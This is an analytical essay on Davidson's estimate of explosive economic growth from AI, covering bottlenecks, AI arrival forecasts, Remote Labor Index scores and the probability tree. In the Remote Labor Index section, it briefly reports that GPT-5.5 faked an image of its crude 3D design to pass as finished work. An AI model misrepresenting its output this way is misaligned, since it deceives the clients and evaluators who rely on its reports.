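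A permissive country could still save a lot of time and money. Dourado cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and attributes most of the increase to dysfunction in the industry. Companies could also test hundreds of drugs at the same time, so slow trials would not necessarily reduce the number of new drugs each year. They would mainly delay research in which the next drug depends on how the last one affected patients.

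*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that economic, legal and physical friction may stand between AI scientists' discoveries and their benefits. This is a good reason to expect science to speed up less than one would predict from the number of AI researchers, but a weaker reason to rule out explosive growth, because output can also grow when people make more of what they already know how to make.

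Davidson used that argument in his reply to Jones. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, but some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services annually. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold without any new inventions. At 30% annual growth, this would take about 18 years.

He added that this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, which is hard to believe. Giving billions of people the houses and travel of today's rich would need an enormous amount of construction, so the example answers the objection about experiments but strengthens the one about materials. Jones objected instead that many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. Davidson thought AI could at least provide the skilled work that poor countries lack, since skilled people who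 move there typically earn high salaries.

### Materials and adjustment

The Earth has enough land and energy for a decade of explosive growth. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, people use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land and energy use grew in step with output, growth of 30% a year would exhaust the habitable land in about 16 years and the sunlight in about 27.

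People may still be unable to reach those resources quickly enough. If a new mine takes ten years to open, a company that wants to meet demand on opening day would have to plan for an economy almost fourteen times as large as the current one. If it waits for prices to rise before starting the mine, the metal will arrive ten years late.

Better technology would reduce the material needed per unit of output. If the metal used per unit fell by 10% a year, 30% growth would still require metal supply to grow by 17% a year, or almost fivefold in a decade. AI could help find deposits, design mines and run the machines. A willing country could shorten its permit process, but it might have to import metals from countries that had not done the same. Davidson gives no figures for any particular material, so it is hard to say whether supply could grow this fast.

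People and institutions might adjust more slowly than machines. Benjamin Jones points out that the change from horses to aircraft replaced stables and coach drivers with airports and a new supply chain. If productivity doubled every two and a half years, such changes would have to happen repeatedly, and the owners of the old equipment would try to stop them.

The cost of scrapping old equipment is less of a problem than it first appears, because equipment left over from the slower economy soon becomes a tiny part of the total. If investment grows by 30% a year, half of everything people have ever built is less than three years old.

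Compensating the people who lose out would also become affordable. If wages start at 60% of income, paying every worker their old wage would take about 27% of output after three years of 30% growth, and about 4% after ten. But governments would have to agree to this early, when it costs most, and displaced workers might not trust them to keep paying.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises work by Charles Jones, also treats organisational and political change as a possible weak link, and forecasts that the effects of AI will spread over a few decades. Such slow adoption could keep growth below 30% even without any bans. But firms or countries that adopt AI much sooner than others could grow at the expense of the slower ones, as in Davidson's argument about one willing country.

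### Choosing to grow slowly

People might also want slow growth. A society might prefer to keep its landscape, give its institutions time to adapt or avoid the risks of very powerful AI. "Bottleneck" is a poor term for this case, because growth below 30% a year would be a success.

A country would find it hard to keep choosing slow growth if this left it much weaker than its rivals. After a decade, a rival that started at the same size and grew by 30% a year would be almost fourteen times as large as the country if the country didn't grow at all, and about eleven times as large if it grew by 2% a year. Even a population that preferred slow growth might feel it had to keep up. Slow growth would be more stable if the major powers agreed on it and could check compliance, or if AI gave them better ways to check.

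It isn't clear whether Davidson's probability for bottlenecks includes the possibility of a deliberate choice to grow slowly. His appendix refers to the list in the main text, which includes regulation but not this choice.

### China, fast-growing firms and bacteria

China's four decades of growth at about 9.5% a year are the best evidence that a large society can build roads, cities and factories very quickly, and that people can adjust to the results. Growth of 30% a year is about three times that rate, but it would require an economy of the same initial size to add more than eight times as much output over a decade. Ten years of growth at 9.5% multiplies output by about 2.5, while ten years at 30% multiplies it by almost 14.

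China could also adopt technologies that other countries had already tested, and trade with economies much larger than its own. A world economy growing by 30% would have to supply its own materials and do its own experiments at the technological frontier. China's growth is therefore better evidence about construction and adjustment than about research.

Businesses that grow by 30% a year have the same advantage on a smaller scale. They hire people from other firms, order machines from existing suppliers and often win customers from competitors. Firms cannot all do this at once. AI workers could solve the hiring problem, but suppliers would also have to grow by 30%, as would their own suppliers. These businesses do show that managers can run an organisation that doubles in size every two or three years. People who grow rich quickly also show that individuals can adjust, but the laws, jobs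 and cities around them do not usually change as fast.

Biological populations are the example least relevant to the world economy. Davidson notes that bacteria can double every ten minutes under ideal conditions, and that phytoplankton, microscopic organisms that drift in water, may double every day. This disproves any claim that complex systems cannot grow by 30% a year. However, if a single bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every ten minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than a day. Real bacteria stop long before that because they run out of food or space. They also multiply by copying themselves, which requires no permits or new inventions.

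In his review of the report, the economist Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it dealt with grew more slowly. The virtual economy would avoid many delays in human adjustment, but it would still need chips and electricity. It would raise GWP as statisticians now measure it only if someone bought the final products, because services that AI firms use up in making other services aren't counted separately. Davidson later said that he wanted to distinguish more clearly between human output and the output that AI systems consume, and that he thought output consumed by AI systems could keep growing by 30% a year for longer.

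For a whole economy at the frontier, the replies about one willing country and faster AI workers matter most. The first is mainly about regulation and the second about thinking time, so they do little to answer the objection that some experiments are slow and a mine can take ten years to open.

### Where the 25% came from

Davidson put the probability that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth at "less than 50%" in the main text and at about 25% in his appendix. He did not calculate either number. In the appendix, he refers back to the list of limits and the five replies, says that he did very little research on the question, and then gives his estimate.

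Davidson wrote that his 25% chance of a bottleneck might be too high. Combined with the 80% chance that AI robots would otherwise tend to cause explosive growth, it gives 60% overall. He would have said about 75% if he had estimated the overall figure directly. With the 80% unchanged, that would imply only about a 6% chance of a bottleneck, which is low for one of the strongest objections.

The chance that at least one of several limits prevents explosive growth can be much larger than the chance that any particular one does. If there are five independent limits, each with a 10% chance of preventing it, the chance that none does is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. If Davidson's seven entries were independent and equally likely, a total of 25% would mean only about 4% for each. Someone who gave regulation and slow experiments a 15% chance each would already have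 a total of 28%, before considering materials or anything unknown.

Davidson's remark that no individual bottleneck is certain to apply offers little reassurance, because the probability that at least one applies can be high even if each one probably doesn't.

The limits are probably not independent, however. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that they may share a cause, such as how good large numbers of AI systems turn out to be at solving problems. If AI easily finds substitutes for scarce metals, it will probably also find ways to do fewer experiments. Bottlenecks then tend to occur together, which makes it less likely that at least one of them occurs. In each row below, five limits each have a 10% chance overall:

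| How the five limits are related | Chance that at least one prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Independent | 41% |
| Half the time AI is good at removing obstacles and each limit has a 2% chance; otherwise each has 18% | 36% |
| Four times in five each limit has a 1% chance; otherwise each has 46% | 23% |
| Either all of them apply or none does | 10% |

Moderate correlation between the five limits hardly changes their combined probability, but strong correlation would lower it from 41% to about 25%. Some limits may be negatively correlated. The more capable AI becomes, the more it might frighten people into regulating it, so regulation could be most likely when materials and experiments cause the least trouble. If the five limits never occurred together, the combined probability would be 50%.

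Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, population growth. If such bottlenecks turn up at a steady rate as growth accelerates, the chance of meeting another before growth becomes ten times faster is about 40%. After looking at land, energy and investment, they thought the true chance was substantially lower. The calculation is a rough check at best because it rests on a single past bottleneck, and it does not include new AI regulation.

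A single probability also hides the combined effect of several limits, none of which would prevent explosive growth alone. If the economy would otherwise grow by 50% a year, and three separate obstacles each reduce growth by a fifth, growth falls to about 26%, below the report's 30% threshold for explosive growth. Removing any one obstacle would bring growth back above 30%. An analyst who examined each obstacle separately would find no bottleneck, because each alone would leave growth at 40%.

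The other problem is that a bottleneck has to last until 2100 to prevent explosive growth this century, which is much more likely if AI arrives late. Suppose people have a 3% chance each year of getting rid of it. The bottleneck then has about a 16% chance of surviving until 2100 if AI arrives in 2040, and a 54% chance if AI arrives in 2080. Davidson used 25% regardless of when AI arrives.

For these reasons, a figure between 25% and 50% seems easier to defend than 25%. A lower figure would be justified only if the limits were strongly correlated or if there were good evidence that people could overcome most of them. Davidson's five replies provide little evidence about materials or experiments.

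If a bottleneck held growth to 20% a year, the economy would miss Davidson's 30% threshold but still double about every four years. He thought that if a bottleneck did appear, there was an 80% chance that growth would already have passed 5% a year. He pointed out that China's income per person had grown by more than 5% every year since 1980, and that the step from 2% to 5% is much smaller than the step from 5% to 30%. But the same unknown bottleneck might already be holding back the leading economies, so he left a 20% chance that it would keep growth below 5%. He described the split as somewhat arbitrary.

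## When capable AI might arrive and what economic data showed

The 80% estimate and the 25% chance of a bottleneck both assume that AI robots, or something with a similar effect on growth, exist. So Davidson also had to judge how capable the AI needs to be, and how likely people are to build it early enough for growth to reach 30% before 2100. He put that chance at about 45%. He did little new research on this and relied mostly on forecasts he and others had already made.

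### How capable the AI has to be

Davidson's growth models suggest three possible thresholds. In the simplest models, growth starts to accelerate once machines' share of income passes a tipping point, such as the 75% in the earlier calculation. He gave this threshold limited weight because it disappears in more general models where the elasticity of substitution can vary. He still gave it some weight because the simple models describe the last hundred years of growth fairly well.

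Davidson put more weight on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers rising above 1. He imagined machines replacing workers one at a time. If machines are perfect substitutes, replacing each worker takes the same amount of capital. If the elasticity is above 1 but finite, one machine might replace the first worker, two the second and three the third, because the easiest jobs are automated first. If it is below 1, no amount of capital can fully replace a worker. Davidson thought explosive growth was plausible if the elasticity rose above 1 in either production or research, and likely if it did in both. But these models treat all work as equally easy to automate.

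Davidson gave most weight to AI that automates tasks very quickly, either by doing them itself or by finding ways for other machines to do them. The task models don't include what determines the pace of automation, so they can't be used to work out how capable AI must be to speed it up.

Another model in his appendix, based on work by Robin Hanson, suggests that AI would have to take over nearly all human work. Long-run growth in this model is

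g = g_A × (α + f × β) / (1 − α − f × β)

Here g_A is the rate at which machines improve, α and β are the shares of income that go to machines and workers, and f is the fraction of human work that machines take over. If machines improve by 3% a year, and the starting shares are 40% for machines, 50% for workers and 10% for land, the results are:

| Human work that machines take over | Long-run growth per year |
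|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 5.6% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 17% |
| All | 27% |

More than half of the increase comes from the last fifth of the work. The result also depends on how fast machines improve. Hanson assumed that computers become twice as productive every two years, and found that growth could rise from 4.3% to 45% a year if they replaced all human labour.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation in production, research and the introduction of new technologies. To have something he could forecast, he chose the virtual worker, meaning one or more AI systems that together match top human workers at any remote task. He called this choice "extremely rough-and-ready".

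A system weaker than a virtual worker might be enough for explosive growth if it automated most tasks and helped firms reorganise the rest. But if capable robots took decades to follow, even a virtual worker might not be enough. Davidson assumed they would follow quickly but did not give his reasons in the study.

### Why the deadline is 2080

AI that could replace every worker would not raise growth to 30% immediately, because people would first have to build enough of it. Suppose the first AI workers add 1% to the labour supply. If their number grows by 10% a year, matching the human workforce takes 48 years. It takes 18 years if their number grows by 30% a year, and about seven if it doubles every year.

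Davidson hadn't looked into this build-up in depth, so he provisionally required the virtual worker to arrive by 2080, leaving twenty years for the build-up before 2100. He thought this was conservative because he expected explosive growth to follow within years.

Moving the deadline into the 2090s would probably add less than ten percentage points to Davidson's 45%, because earlier forecasts rise only modestly with a later deadline. Cotra's best guess rises from about 70% by 2080 to about 80% by 2100, and the central estimate in Davidson's earlier report rises from about 15% to about 20%.

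### How three forecasts became 45%

Davidson took a weighted average of three forecasts:

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

He rounded the result to 45%. The three forecasts are about slightly different things, and none is exactly about a virtual worker:

| Source | What it forecasts | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, with Davidson's adjustment | When developers can afford the computation needed for transformative AI | 50% | 0.7 |
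| A 2017 survey of AI researchers | When machines can do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's earlier report | When software can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money | 15% | 0.15 |

Cotra's best guess was 70%, with a low-end estimate of 40% and a high-end estimate of 90%. Davidson's 50% is closer to the low end, mostly because he gave less weight to what she called "short horizon" paths, in which developers can train a capable system on tasks that give feedback almost immediately, such as predicting the next word in a text. If a system must instead learn from tasks that take days or months to show a result, training requires far more computation, and developers have to wait longer before they can afford it.

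He also doubted that software with human-level analytic and scientific skills would be enough without human-level robotics. This fits poorly with his assumption that a virtual worker would soon lead to capable robots. If that assumption is right, the need for robotics might add a few years, which the 2080 deadline already allows for.

Davidson's 45% survey figure is the average of two very different estimates for 2080. Some researchers were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers implied about a 60% chance by 2080. Others were asked when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers implied about a 25% chance by 2075, which Davidson extended to about 30% by 2080.

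Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the chance for occupations should be at least as high as the chance for tasks, but it was only half as high. The average therefore combines two inconsistent sets of answers, and a different question might have changed it substantially. Both questions also include physical work, which is more than Davidson's threshold requires.

His own earlier report used historical analogies to estimate how likely human-level AI was, before considering detailed evidence. It put the probability by 2080 at between 4% and 30%. Averaging this starting estimate with those of Cotra and the researchers is questionable, because they had already considered more specific evidence. The usual method is to adjust the starting estimate in light of the evidence, after which it needs no separate weight.

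The effect of these choices on the 44% is easy to calculate:

| Change to the calculation | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 |
|---|---|
| Leave out Davidson's earlier report and keep the other weights in proportion | 49% |
| Use Cotra's best guess of 70% | 58% |
| Use the lowest figure from every source | 33% |
| Use the highest figure from every source | 76.5% |

Cotra's framework matters most, since changing its forecast by ten percentage points changes the total by seven. Davidson was confident of much less than 45%. In the blog post, Open Philanthropy gave only "> 30%" as the chance that human-level AI arrives in time.

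### How the forecasts have changed

Later forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and gave it about a 60% chance by 2050. That is higher than the 50% chance by 2080 that Davidson took from her framework.

Katja Grace and colleagues, who had run the 2017 survey, put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The date for outperforming people in every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still almost seventy years after the date for every task.

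Davidson's own views seem to have changed too. According to 80,000 Hours' *#150*, a podcast interview about models he built after the 2021 study, AI capabilities are likely to improve a thousandfold in a single year within the next 15 years, roughly four decades before 2080. This forecast is about the pace of AI progress and doesn't directly give a date for the virtual worker, but it is hard to reconcile with only a 45% chance of one by 2080.

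There is less reason to change the estimate from Davidson's earlier report, because recent AI systems have little effect on historical analogies. This is another reason to give that report less weight as better evidence becomes available. Even with Davidson's original weights, raising the Cotra figure to 80% and the survey figure to 60% would bring the combined probability to 67%.

### A test on paid remote work

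Forecasters in 2021 had no good test of whether AI could do a remote worker's job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that uses real freelance projects, including product design, architecture, video animation and data analysis. For each project, an AI system receives the client's instructions and files and must produce finished work.

The 240 projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time.

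In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Those projects accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients had paid for the full set, or about 1.2%. Some of the AI systems' failures were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. AI systems did best at sound editing, simple images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

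By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% for July.) Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The best system therefore went from completing 6 of the 240 projects to completing about 99 in thirteen months. With 240 projects, luck could move a score near 40% by about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10. Another 27-fold increase would bring the score to about 95%, which at the same pace would happen around the end of 2027.

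That projection is generous, because part of the improvement came from changes to the test setup that researchers can make only once. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system that criticised drafts until it judged them acceptable or the budget ran out. The remaining projects may also be harder than those AI has already learned to do.

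Davidson doubted Cotra's best guess mainly because he thought AI might need expensive training on tasks with slow feedback. If so, one might expect AI to do worse on longer projects. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, however, success was flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. This is only indirect evidence, because the time a person needs for a project is not the same as the time an AI system waits for feedback in training. A digital artist may spend many hours on work that a model produces in minutes, while transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but still difficult for AI.

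Robotics has also improved, at least in simulation. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test called RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Simulated robots don't wear out or drop real objects, so these scores are weak evidence about how soon factories could use real robots, but they support Davidson's expectation that progress in general AI would carry over to robots.

### What a high score would leave open

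An AI system could score 100% on the index without being a virtual worker, because the index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't easily check in a web browser, including much programming.

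These omissions matter because a virtual worker would have to start businesses and carry out cutting-edge research. Such work often begins with a vague problem and continues for months, and people may not know for years whether they did it well. The projects in the index start with complete instructions and end when the worker hands over the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but concluded that high scores would not imply that AI could fully automate digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

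AI is particularly weak at checking work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its average matched theirs on older models. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of the work by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D design for a bathroom. Noticing this requires opening the design file and looking at the shapes. A firm that had to pay people to find such mistakes would save much less than one would expect from the automation rate.

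The headline score also understates how much cost matters. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, three quarters of the median price of the human work. AI prices tend to fall, but a system that costs almost as much as a person would do little to multiply the labour supply.

Davidson's 45% chance by 2080 now looks much too low for the kind of work in the index, since AI already completes two fifths of the projects with 54 years to go. The virtual worker is a more demanding standard, but the speed of progress is still a good reason to raise the estimate. Most of the remaining doubt is about research, management and other long, poorly defined work, which the index hardly tests.

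### Nordhaus's search for early signs

If explosive growth were close, it might already be visible in some part of the economy. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected total output. In 2021 Davidson found no sector that was growing anywhere near 30% a year and could plausibly come to make up most of the economy.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for subtler signs in American data, using a model in which technology makes machines steadily more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 1, machines' share of income and the growth rate both keep rising, although output never becomes infinite.

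An economy heading for explosive growth should show changes long before growth reaches 30%. For example, capital's share of income should rise, and capital should accumulate faster and faster. Nordhaus devised seven tests for such changes, using total factor productivity (TFP), real wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five tests suggested that explosive growth was not approaching. The other two found trends towards it, but these were so slow that, if they continued, explosive growth would begin only around 2100.

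He also ran three of the tests on information technology alone, with slightly more favourable results. Information equipment's share of the capital stock was rising, but too slowly to bring explosive growth within a century. Another test pointed towards explosive growth without giving a date, and the last pointed away from it.

These results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his probability for 2050 to 2100. The data ended in 2014, and he didn't know how many years of warning such figures would give. He expected them to change before GDP growth did, but after data on machine learning alone. The condition on capital's share of income affected his probabilities in the same way.

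He also cited work by the technology economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that economic effects can lag decades behind a technology. This helps explain how AI could be improving quickly while productivity figures remain disappointing. It also weakens the case for an early explosion, because the same lag could delay the effects of a virtual worker.

A more basic problem with extending Nordhaus's trends is that they come from an economy in which machines could not replace most workers. If AI becomes able to do so, the elasticity could change within a few years, and a gradual trend from before the change would give the wrong date for explosive growth. The tests are good at detecting a slow approach to explosive growth, but they can't show whether a new technology will start it suddenly.

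### Fast growth in a small industry

Davidson wondered whether machine learning might be an early sign of explosive growth. He cited a forecast that the market for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Many small industries grow that fast for a while without affecting the wider economy. He thought machine learning might be different because it could eventually do a large part of intellectual work.

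Even an industry that kept growing at that rate would take a long time to affect world growth. Suppose an AI industry grows by 42% a year and everything else grows by 3%:

| Industry's starting share of world output | Years until it adds one percentage point to world growth | Years until world growth passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 24 |
| 1% | 3 | 17 |

World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an industry with a 0.1% share produces a little over $100 billion. It could grow very fast for ten years before most economists noticed a difference in the world total. Growth in world output would then pass 30% only 14 years later. If the industry doubled every year instead, that interval would be about five years.

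The calculation assumes that the industry's share of spending rises as its output grows. The falling share of American business income that goes to computers shows that this need not happen. If the price of AI services fell as quickly as their supply grew, they could spread everywhere and remain a small part of the economy. Their effect would then have to appear as higher productivity in the industries that use them.

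AI companies' revenue is also a poor guide to economic growth. Total output does not separately count what other firms pay for AI to help produce their own services. Revenue can grow because customers move their spending from other software, which adds nothing to total output.

Investment in AI can also be misleading, because a new data centre adds to world output when people build it, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. Heavy spending on chips and power stations can therefore raise growth for several years without making the economy more productive. Such spending is necessary for an AI-driven growth explosion but doesn't show that one has begun. Faster TFP growth across many industries would be much stronger evidence, especially if it continued after the construction boom ended.

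Freelancing is a useful market to watch because AI systems can already do some of the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This is what one would expect if AI takes over some tasks and people move to others, as they have in earlier automation, and it does not yet show that AI can replace workers altogether.

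Davidson's two judgements about timing fit together poorly. He used economic data to lower the chance of explosive growth before 2040, assuming that signs of it would appear in the data about two decades in advance. But he also called the 2080 deadline conservative, expecting a virtual worker to bring about explosive growth within years. If the second assumption is right, productivity and output could look ordinary until shortly before the explosion, and tests of what AI can do would give a better warning than national statistics. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly has good reason to trust the economic data more, but should also set the deadline for the virtual worker well before 2080.

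## How the estimates were combined into one probability

Davidson combined his estimates in Appendix G of the study and explained there how he chose his probabilities. He called the method a pragmatic guide, warned that it relied on vague concepts and difficult judgement calls, and thought others might not find it useful for choosing their own numbers.

The method is a probability tree. The first question is whether people develop capable enough AI in time, and each answer leads to further questions. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up the paths that end in explosive growth gives the total:

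P = a × t × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × e

- a is the chance that capable enough AI arrives in time, 45%.
- t is the chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, 80%.
- b is the chance that an unanticipated bottleneck prevents it, 25%.
- e is the chance of explosive growth without such AI, 2%.

The first part comes to 27% and the second to 1.1%. The total is 28.1%, which Davidson rounded to 30%.

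### Eight paths and four outcomes

The same tree gives probabilities for slower growth. It has eight paths:

| Path | Calculation | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives, tends to cause explosive growth and meets no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| The same, but a bottleneck stops growth somewhere between 5% and 30% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 7.2% | Significant increase |
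| The same, but the bottleneck keeps growth below 5% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 1.8% | Exponential |
| AI arrives but has no such tendency, and growth holds steady | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Exponential |
| AI arrives but has no such tendency, and growth slows | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Sub-exponential |
| AI doesn't arrive, but growth explodes anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| AI doesn't arrive, and growth holds steady | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Exponential |
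| AI doesn't arrive, and growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Sub-exponential |

Davidson defined the four outcomes by the yearly growth of world output per person:

| Outcome | Definition | Sum of the paths | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Above 30% for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | 28.1% | 30% |
| Significant increase | Never explosive, but above 5% for more than twenty years, starting before 2100 | 7.2% | 8% |
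| Exponential | Neither of the above, with an average between 1.5% and 5% | 25.2% | 25% |
| Sub-exponential | Neither of the first two, with an average below 1.5% | 39.5% | 40% |
| Total | | 100% | 103% |

The published figures add up to 103% because Davidson rounded each to one significant figure or to the nearest 5%, to avoid false precision. Rounding doesn't explain the 8% figure, since 7.2% would round to 7%. A 50% chance of AI arriving in time would give exactly 8% and still fit the other three published figures, so the 8% may be left over from an earlier version of the estimate.

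Davidson first estimated that if AI arrives but has no tendency to cause explosive growth, there is a 65% chance that growth slows and a 35% chance that it holds steady. He used the same split for a world without such AI. (A footnote gives the first number as about 60%.) He then settled on 50% for each, because very advanced AI might help to sustain growth even if it couldn't make growth explode. Keeping the original split would move only 1.4 percentage points between the bottom two outcomes and would not change either published figure.

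He also did not say which outcome should include the 1.8% probability of a bottleneck that keeps growth below 5%. The table counts it as exponential growth, but counting it as sub-exponential would fit the published figures equally well.

### What the definitions include

The study's main text measures total output, but its appendix measures output per person. This makes almost no difference to the threshold, because if population grew by 0.5% a year, 30% growth per person would mean 30.65% growth in total.

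The condition about duration matters more. Under the main definition, a single year of growth above 30% before 2100 would be enough. The appendix requires more than ten years, which rules out a short boom or a quick recovery from a disaster. But only the start has to come before 2100, so explosive growth from 2099 to 2110 would count.

Shorter booms are classified oddly under the ten-year condition. Suppose growth runs at just over 30% for eight years and at 2% in every other year until 2100. The boom alone makes people about eight times richer, but it is too short to count as explosive growth or as a significant increase. Average growth over the whole period is slightly below 5%, so this future counts as "exponential". A surge that ends when a few tasks that still need humans start to limit growth could easily fit this description.

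The names of the bottom two outcomes are also a little misleading, because Davidson defined them by average growth rather than by whether growth speeds up or slows down. For example, steady growth of 1.4% a year would count as sub-exponential. In a footnote, he translated the 1.5% limit for world output per person into frontier growth of roughly 1% a year, about half the frontier's rate since 1900.

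### Growth without advanced AI

Davidson gave two reasons for allowing a 2% chance of explosive growth without advanced AI. First, economists in 1600 could hardly have imagined what would drive the industrial revolution, and people today might be just as unable to imagine the next acceleration. Second, other technologies might have the same effect as AI. If engineers could run copies of human minds on computers, a richer economy could again have more workers. Biotechnology might also make people more capable, and they would then improve biotechnology faster.

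Davidson kept this estimate at 2% because he trusted theories in which past acceleration came from a growing number of minds. Under those theories, growth can't explode again without AI or another technology that greatly increases the number or ability of minds. He was less sure of this estimate than of his others and thought 5% to 10% could be reasonable.

It is hard to be more precise because the two rough calculations from the long record of growth gave very different results. The chance of another tenfold rise in growth within 80 years was 1.3% if such rises happen at random over time, and 36% if they happen as the economy grows. Giving pure ignorance a 20% weight would therefore contribute between 0.3% and 7%. Davidson's 2% is within that range, but it looks slightly low because it also has to cover copies of human minds and radical biotechnology.

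Davidson gave a 65% chance that growth slows if AI doesn't arrive and growth doesn't explode. He started with the 75% weight he gave to semi-endogenous theories, which imply slower growth as population growth falls. Growth might hold up even if these theories are right, for example if the share of people working in research rises fast enough. It might also slow for another reason if they are wrong, such as a shortage of natural resources.

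He assumed that the chance of growth holding up even if the theories are right equals the chance of it slowing even if they are wrong, so the two cancel out. With a 75% chance that the theories are right, this would be true if, for instance, growth held up in 10% of the cases where they are right and slowed in 30% of the cases where they are wrong, since each comes to 7.5% of all cases. Finally, he subtracted ten percentage points because AI that falls short of replacing workers might still raise the growth rate.

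In the blog post, Open Philanthropy gave stagnation a central estimate of about 40%, as in the appendix, and a minimum of 25%. The minimum was for a scenario in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years by 2100, which means total growth of about 1.4% a year.

### From more than 10% to about 30%

The study and the blog post contain several versions of the main figure:

| Version | How Davidson reached it |
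|---|---|
| More than 10% | More than 30% for AI in time, multiplied by more than one third for explosive growth if it arrives |
| About 25% | Central estimate in the blog post, which refers readers to Appendix G |
| About 30% | The full tree in Appendix G |
| 15% to 60% | What he might have said on a different day |

The first version is a minimum, which is easy to mistake for a best estimate. A reader who shared the study on the forum LessWrong inferred from the 10% that Davidson was more sceptical than most of his colleagues. Davidson was more sceptical than Cotra about when AI would arrive, but his central estimate of the probability of explosive growth was almost three times the 10% minimum.

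If the 80% is right, the one-third minimum allows a 58% chance of a bottleneck, while Davidson put that chance at less than 50% in the main text. Someone could therefore disagree with him quite strongly about regulation or slow experiments and still accept the 10%, as long as they agreed with him about the arrival of AI.

Davidson didn't explain why the blog post gives 25% and the appendix 30%, but rounding may account for the difference. The paths in which AI causes the explosion add up to 27%, which rounds to 25% to the nearest five percentage points. Adding the 1.1% for an explosion without such AI gives 28.1%, which rounds to 30%.

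The range from 15% to 60%, or half to twice the central estimate, describes how much Davidson's judgement might vary from day to day. It isn't a statistical margin of error. To reach 60%, he would have to be much more confident that AI will arrive, because with a 45% chance of arrival the total could not exceed about 46%, even if such AI were certain to cause explosive growth. If he put the chance of such AI causing explosive growth at 75%, he would need about a 79% chance of arrival to get 60%.

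He could get down to 15% by lowering either the chance of arrival to about 22% or the chance of explosive growth after arrival to about 31%, slightly below the one third he was prepared to defend.

### Which estimates matter most

The table below shows the total for different inputs. The first row uses all of Davidson's estimates from the tree, and each other row changes only the inputs it lists.

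| Change to the inputs | Recalculated chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Chance of a bottleneck is 50% | 19% |
| Chance that AI tends to cause explosive growth is 60% | 21% |
| Chance of explosive growth once AI arrives is 75%, Davidson's direct judgement | 35% |
| Chance of explosive growth without such AI is 10% | 33% |
| Chance that AI arrives in time is 33%, using the lowest figure from each forecast | 21% |
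| Chance that AI arrives in time is 67%, using later forecasts | 41% |
| Chance that AI arrives in time is 90% | 54% |
| Chance that AI arrives in time is 90%, and chance of a bottleneck is 50% | 36% |

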